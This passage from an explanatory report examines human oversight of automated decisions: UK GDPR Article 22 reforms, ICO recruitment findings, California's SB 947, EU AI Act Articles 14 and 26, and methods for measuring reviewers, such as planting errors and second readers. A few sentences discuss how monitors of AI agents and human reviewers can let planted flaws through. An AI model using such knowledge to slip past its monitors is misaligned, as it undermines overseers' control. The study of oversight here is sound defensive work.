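| 22C | For all other solely automated significant decisions, requires the organisation to inform the person, let her make representations, let her obtain human intervention and let her contest the decision. |
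| 22D | Lets a minister make regulations on which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, and add to the safeguards. |

A British bank can therefore rely on its model alone to refuse ordinary applicants, without showing that this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, thinks the change has "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". Applicants have lost the general ban, but banks also have less reason to pretend that a person made the decision.

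Whether applicants are worse off depends partly on what the bank would have done under the old rule. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people a month. Having an officer spend five minutes on each file before refusal would take about 83 hours. If the bank automates the refusals and 50 people contest them, giving each a half-hour review takes 25 hours. Those 50 get far more attention than they would have before, but the other 950 get none, and some of them will have had a good case without knowing it.

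Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve them. A government that wanted to help businesses could use these regulations to declare that a certain kind of quick check is meaningful, and a later government could declare that it isn't.

### Employers who thought they were only taking advice

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined how this threshold works in recruitment. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

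Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the tools typically scored each candidate's suitability, and a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But managers with many applications often seemed not to look at the low-scoring candidates at all. In the ICO's case study, a manager has been trained to review every score, which is red, amber or green. She reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

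So decisions in one recruitment round can fall on both sides of the threshold. The successful candidate had a person's full attention, while a rejected one had almost none and should have received the safeguards in Article 22C. Because the manager checks only the high scores, she may spot a weak candidate whom the tool overrated, but she will never find a strong one whom it underrated.

Employers save time by reading only the applications that score green. If 400 people apply and each application takes five minutes to read properly, reading them all takes more than 33 hours. If 40 score green, reading only those takes less than three and a half hours. The ICO accepts that the tools are meant to save labour. It says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or automate openly and apply the safeguards.

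It also rejects the argument that a decision has human involvement because people designed the scoring. They do that work long before any particular person applies, so they can't change her result. By this reasoning, the people involved in the bank's case would probably fall into the following groups.

| Person | Can she change this applicant's result before it takes effect? | Is the decision solely automated? |
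|---|---|---|
| Committee member who sets the cut-off | No | Yes |
| Officer who reads and weighs the file | Yes | No |
| Officer who confirms without reading | Only on paper | Yes |
| Supervisor who watches the totals | Not in the individual case | Yes |
| Reviewer who hears appeals | Only afterwards | Yes, but she can provide the safeguard |

The committee and the supervisor may do more for applicants as a group than an officer who has a minute per file. But neither helps the bank meet the threshold, because the law applies to the decision about each applicant separately.

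In its report of 14 September 2026 on human rights and the regulation of AI, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

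The committee's standard of independence is demanding if taken strictly. The surest way to keep a system's output from shaping a reviewer's opinion is to have her record that opinion before she sees the output. This can also make her reject more good advice, as it did with the veterinary radiologists. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. None of this is law, and the government may decline it.

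### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

A rule that covers only decisions based "solely" on an automated system does not apply when a manager glances at something besides the score. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2027, adds a lower threshold for employers. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on the system's output, a person must review that output together with other relevant information.

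The lower threshold makes it harder to escape the law with a token reviewer. If a rule covers only decisions based "solely" on an automated system, an employer with a weak reviewer will argue that she was involved. Under California's rule, that argument may free the employer from the ban but still leave it with the duty of proper review. But "primarily" is a matter of degree, and the employer is the first to judge whether it applies. A manager who has read a worker's file and the system's warning may not know which persuaded her. The experiments on advice suggest that researchers would also struggle to tell, unless they could compare her decision with one made without the warning.

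### Oversight as a design duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead attaches duties to the system, whether an officer decides every case or none. These duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness.

Article 14 mainly sets duties for the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. These measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, and one that builds its own model is both provider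 and deployer.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and detect anomalies | Follow the instructions for use, and choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Over-reliance | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | No separate duty that names it |
| Disagreement | Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | Give overseers the necessary authority and support |
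| Stopping | Provide a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system safely | Suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if the system may present a serious risk |

The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This last duty is broader than Article 22 because it also covers applicants whose cases an officer really did decide.

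Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The Act rarely specifies how many people must check a result. Separate confirmation matters because two officers who confer, or who both see the system's confidence score first, may make the same mistake.

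Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law because the bias is a psychological tendency. It describes the bias as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. The duty is to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily reduce it. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study knew how the AI had performed, yet on average its help didn't make them more accurate. The article also doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice, which did more harm in several of the earlier medical studies. A warning against relying on the AI might make that error more common.

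These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Commission had proposed a delay because the supporting standards and guidelines were late. It missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the European standards bodies had fallen behind too. The standards matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Whoever writes the standard on human oversight will therefore strongly influence what "effectively" means in practice. Depending on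 what the standard requires, providers may have to supply documents and screen features or run tests with real overseers.

### Human judgement over weapons

Military policy also treats oversight as a matter of design. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary by weapon, and a person need not approve each target. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target before launch may have exercised judgement. The bank's credit committee does something similar when it sets a cut-off, but its work wouldn't count as human involvement under Article 22.

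Governments have not agreed on a common rule for autonomous weapons. After 13 years of discussion, they decided at a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting one. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that the conference left open whether it will be legally binding. The negotiators will face the same choice as other lawmakers, between requiring a person to decide on each use of force and requiring weapons that people can control. Speed matters much more in their case, because a person who has to approve every shot against incoming missiles may be too slow to stop them.

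### How each technique can fail

A legal threshold for human involvement can reward an organisation for reviewing cases badly. Suppose two British banks each refuse 1,000 applicants. One automates the refusals openly, so it must inform the applicants, hear their objections and have a person reconsider if they ask. The other pays an officer to click "confirm" after 20 seconds on each file, which takes less than six hours in total. If nobody checks whether the officer really reviewed the files, the second bank owes its applicants none of these safeguards, and they are worse off because a person was nominally involved.

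The word "meaningful" should prevent this, and on the ICO's reasoning the second bank's decisions would count as solely automated. But enforcing the rule requires finding out what the officer did, and a refused applicant sees only a letter, which may look the same from both banks. Regulators can investigate, but slowly. The French drivers' organisation complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026, four years after the period it covers. OQ complained in 2018 and waited five years for an answer on what Article 22 means.

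A stricter threshold could also make decisions worse. If regulators took agreement with the model as a sign that officers weren't thinking, the bank could protect itself by telling officers to disagree more often. Their override rates would look better to regulators, but if the model is good, extra reversals on a hunch would mostly turn right decisions into wrong ones.

A design duty avoids the all-or-nothing line and covers the many workplaces where a person decides with a system's help. It also gives a bank some leverage over its supplier, which has to provide the means to understand and override the model. But a bank can comply with much of it on paper by buying a model with an override button, training officers on automation bias, and naming one of them as the overseer. Like the Polish job centre counsellors, that officer may be too busy to use her authority. Article 26 requires "necessary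 support", which ought to include time, but it doesn't mention time or limit how many cases one person may oversee.

The AI Act's oversight duties also give the applicant no right to a decision by a person. She benefits if they make the bank's officers better at catching mistakes, but she can't use Article 14 to demand that an officer look at her file. For that she still needs Article 22 of the GDPR, which means showing that nobody really looked at it. The logs the bank must keep may not help her, because they record what the system did and won't show whether an officer opened the file unless they were designed to.

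## How organisations can test and support oversight

A bank can comply with the law on human oversight without finding out whether its loan officer catches the model's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments have also failed to check whether oversight works. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills, on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, but Green concluded from the research that people usually can't.

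Green also thinks these policies make bad systems look acceptable. An agency that doubts whether an algorithm is accurate enough to decide alone can add a human reviewer and use it anyway. If the reviewer can't catch the errors, the public gets a faulty system that it might otherwise have rejected. He thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

### Evidence before use

Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency must explain in writing why it suits the decision. Green considers some uses, such as police facial recognition, unacceptable however accurate the software is. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is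 trustworthy, the algorithm can decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases people should also decide alone, unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency must also show that its staff can oversee the system. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then testing the professionals who will use the system, and monitoring them after it goes live. The public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the agency uses the system on real cases. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. A private bank doesn't answer to a council, but its regulator could demand similar evidence.

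Testing how well people oversee an AI system is expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that testing takes expertise in psychology or user research, and that an organisation may have to repeat it when its software or staff change. A checklist costs much less. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. A bank could pass that check even if its officers never caught a mistake. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using experiments where a checklist leaves the answer unclear. That seems sensible for a small lender, but a bank that decides thousands of applications a month can afford a proper test.

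Green's approach also favours existing practice. In the mixed cases, he would keep people deciding alone until tests support using the algorithm, but he doesn't require a comparable test of the people. In the large bail study, an estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, so waiting a long time for proof could also harm defendants. Organisations should test unaided staff in the same way as staff who use software.

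Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues against human oversight itself. He says people mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that they should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. A loan officer who did this would have to ignore news that an applicant's employer had closed, unless the commitment made an exception for decisive facts that the model lacks.

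An applicant may still want to appeal to a person even if routine review adds nothing, and organisations have good reason to let her. She can bring facts that neither the model nor the officer had, and she can get an answer from somebody who has to justify it. Green is sceptical of appeals because people have to know about them and pursue them after the decision has done harm. Offering appeals also doesn't excuse using a poor model.

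### What staff need from their employer

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025*, its guidance on what makes oversight effective. The guidance builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which says overseers need the power to change an outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. The EDPS adds practical conditions, including enough time, proper training and freedom from pressure to agree with the system.

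In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Pressure to agree with an automated system can stop people from overruling it, even when they have the authority to do so. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without proper review. In Poland, some job centre managers discouraged counsellors from changing the computer's profiles, or even forbade it, because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

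A reviewer can see at a glance whether a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. The EDPS recommends training staff with examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. Green cites studies in which training did not eliminate the bias.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that research and the AI Act focus too much on one person and a machine. She thinks how well people oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. For example, an officer who used to ask a colleague about an odd file may stop asking once a model gives her a confident figure. She may also need the developers to tell her what the model leaves out, and an applicant to tell her that the file is wrong. Banks did not test this argument in a trial, but it is consistent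 with the results from the Colorado child protection teams, who discussed every case and did better with a score.

Adding overseers doesn't help if nobody knows who is responsible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed a template for recording who oversees what. When they applied it to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

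### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The crumple zone in a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, in Elish's words, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

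Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to equip the department with such an inaccurate tool.

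The operator may also share the blame with her employer. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction kept her from reacting in time and that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention.

The EDPS recommends investigating why the whole arrangement failed, including the alerts and procedures, before blaming the operator. A bank, for example, could ask whether other officers would have made the same mistake. If nine out of ten would have missed the error in the time allowed, disciplining the one who did won't prevent the next error. To find out, the bank has to measure how well its officers review.

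### When review makes decisions worse

Whether review improves accuracy depends on three figures. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review raises accuracy only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The left side is the share of all cases that she fixes, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

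Suppose the bank's model decides 500 applications with an error rate *e* of 2 per cent, so it gets 10 wrong and 490 right. The officer catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 4 errors and creates about 5, so the bank would have made about one fewer error without her. To break even, she would have to catch 49 per cent of the errors.

Her override rate gives no hint of this. She overrides about 9 decisions in 500, or 1.8 per cent, which is very close to the model's error rate of 2 per cent. A manager might conclude that she finds nearly every mistake, although more than half of her overrides are wrong. Officers of very different quality can have the same override rate:

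| Officer | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Overrides in 500 | Fixed | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 0.2% | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| The officer above | 40% | 1% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Overrides at random | 1.8% | 1.8% | 9 | 0.2 | 8.8 |

The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. As with approvals of an AI agent's actions, that figure alone can't show whether the officers were using their own judgement.

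The formula gives all errors equal weight and applies only when overturning a wrong answer produces the right one, as it does when there are only two options. If the errors the officer fixes are twice as harmful as those she creates, her 4 corrections count as 8 and outweigh the 5 new errors.

Telling the officer to be more suspicious won't necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for evidence of a problem until they have enough to act. If the officer acts on weaker evidence, she will catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. She needs better evidence, for example from a call to the employer, to catch more errors without overturning more correct decisions.

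Better models also make the condition harder to meet. If the officer overturns 1 per cent of correct decisions and the model errs on fewer than about 1 per cent of cases, she will add more errors than she removes, even if she catches every one the model makes. The bank could instead send her only the files on which errors are more common. How well a system picks those files can matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

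### Planting errors

The bank can't work out *c* or *f* from its ordinary records, because nobody knows which of the model's decisions were wrong. It could plant errors and count how many the officers catch.

Many airports have for years tested their security screeners with threat image projection, which inserts stored images of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. They do this because screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Screeners quickly learn whether they caught the planted weapon. The airport records the share they detect, and at many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test.

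*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined the system at one European airport, where screeners caught 88 per cent of the planted threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about 34 per cent looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay in an implausible hiding place. The share was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. Screeners who learn to spot odd-looking images can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

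*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. The first planted errors were so basic that the systems caught them all, and the harder versions often involved deleting information. A bank's test would also be too easy if it planted only crude mistakes, such as an income with an extra zero. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant errors, and also submitted a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. Neither test measured people, but both designs would suit loan files. The bank would also need clean files to count false alarms, since planted errors measure only *c*.

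The number of planted errors determines how precise the result can be. The 95 per cent margin of error for a catch rate is roughly

1.96 × √( *c*(1 − *c*) / *n* )

where *n* is the number of planted errors. If the true rate is near 50 per cent, 100 planted errors give a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, and 25 give a margin of about 20. The bank could spread 100 errors over 20 officers to measure the office as a whole, but five each would say very little about any one officer.

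Measuring *f* takes many more files, because small differences matter. In the example, review breaks even when the officer overturns about 0.8 per cent of correct decisions, and she overturns 1 per cent. With 490 correct files, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, which is far too wide to distinguish the two rates. The bank would need roughly 12,000 correct files to do so.

The bank also has to decide how often to plant errors. If it planted them in 2 per cent of files, to match the model's own error rate, it would need 5,000 files to plant 100. Planting them more often would shorten the test, but officers who keep finding errors are likely to stay more alert than usual, so the test would overstate how well they normally catch them. The extra alertness would still improve their work if it carried over to real errors. The software must also cancel each planted error before it affects an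 applicant.

The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" as an option for organisations to consider. In this exercise, an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is real.

### What recent tests have found

In the test of Claude Code, professional testers refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands. Each tester saw only one such command, however, so this rate applies to the group and can't be used to tell which testers were careful.

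Medical records offer more encouraging evidence. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. When errors are that common, a reviewer can easily correct more than she introduces. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

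It is less clear how well people catch errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which AI summaries of clinical records contained invented details in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent. A doctor who reads 20 such summaries a day would see an invented detail about every three or four days, rarely enough that her attention could lapse. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) reported an audit of 50 AI drafts that contained only one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is far too few to estimate how often doctors catch such inventions.

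Neither these studies nor the airport figures show whether planting errors makes people better at catching real ones. More broadly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that few studies observe people overseeing AI at work. A bank could help fill this gap by planting errors in the files of a randomly chosen half of its officers, then having experts recheck a sample of both groups' ordinary decisions.

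Organisations that use AI to check other AI would need to test the automatic monitors and the human reviewers together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents, counting those that get past both the monitors and the reviewers, and measuring how long each flaw takes to flag, review and fix. The proposal has no results so far, but this kind of test would show whether the monitors fail to send serious flaws to the reviewers. A test of the reviewers alone would miss that failure, because they could still catch every flaw they were shown.

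### A second reader

Organisations can also catch more errors by having two people check each decision. The EDPS distinguishes between second reviewers who see the first reviewer's judgement and those who don't. A blind second review costs as much, but the second reviewer is less likely to simply agree with the first.

How the bank combines the two opinions matters as much as having them. Suppose that, for the same 500 applications, every officer catches 40 per cent of errors, overturns 1 per cent of correct decisions, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

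| Rule for overturning the model | Errors fixed | Errors created |
|---|---|---|
| One officer objects, with no second reader | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Either of two officers objects | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Both officers object | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Both object, or a third agrees with the one who does | 3.5 | 0.15 |

Letting either officer overturn the model catches the most errors but also introduces the most new ones. Asking a third officer to settle disagreements keeps most of the benefit of a single officer's corrections and introduces almost no new errors. The third officer would read only about 15 of the 500 files, but the second officer has to read all 500, which is a lot of work to correct three or four mistakes.

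Real officers would do worse than this because their mistakes are likely to overlap. The bank can measure the overlap by planting the same errors in several officers' files and checking how often they miss the same ones.

### Logs and appeals

An organisation also needs records of ordinary work. The ICO recommends logging each override and the reasons for it, and having a process for overturning reviewers' decisions that turn out to be wrong. According to LOTI and Shoosmiths, an Austrian court counted record-keeping and independent review among the factors against treating decisions as solely automated.

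A log of overrides leaves out the errors that the officer accepted. The bank should also record her agreements, including what the screen showed her, which documents she opened and any judgement she wrote down before seeing the model's estimate. If she later misses a forged payslip, the log can show whether she ever had it in front of her. This protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also lets her employer watch her closely, and officers who know this may open documents just to look diligent.

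Even a detailed log of what reviewers did doesn't show how well they did it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9 per cent of 960 AI-written notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 per cent for one doctor to 69.3 per cent for another. The doctor who changed least may have been careless or may have had the best drafts, and the one who changed most may have been fixing errors or imposing a personal style. To find out, an organisation has to link the log to what happened later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes doing this for AI-written research work by recording whether a person reviewed each output, what defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find.

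Appeals can reveal mistakes that the bank's own staff don't know to look for. The EDPS recommends using them, along with surveys and anonymous reports, to find blind spots and patterns of bias. But the people who appeal are not typical of everyone the bank refuses. If the bank refuses 200 applicants in a month, 10 appeal and 6 succeed, it can't conclude that 60 per cent of its refusals were wrong, or that only 6 were.

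The organisation could learn more by reopening 50 of the other 190 refusals, chosen at random. If 3 of those turn out to be wrong, there are probably around 11 wrong refusals among the 190, which is more than the appeals found, though the margin of error is wide. The officers would have to phone the 50 applicants, because rereading the forms won't reveal facts that were left out.
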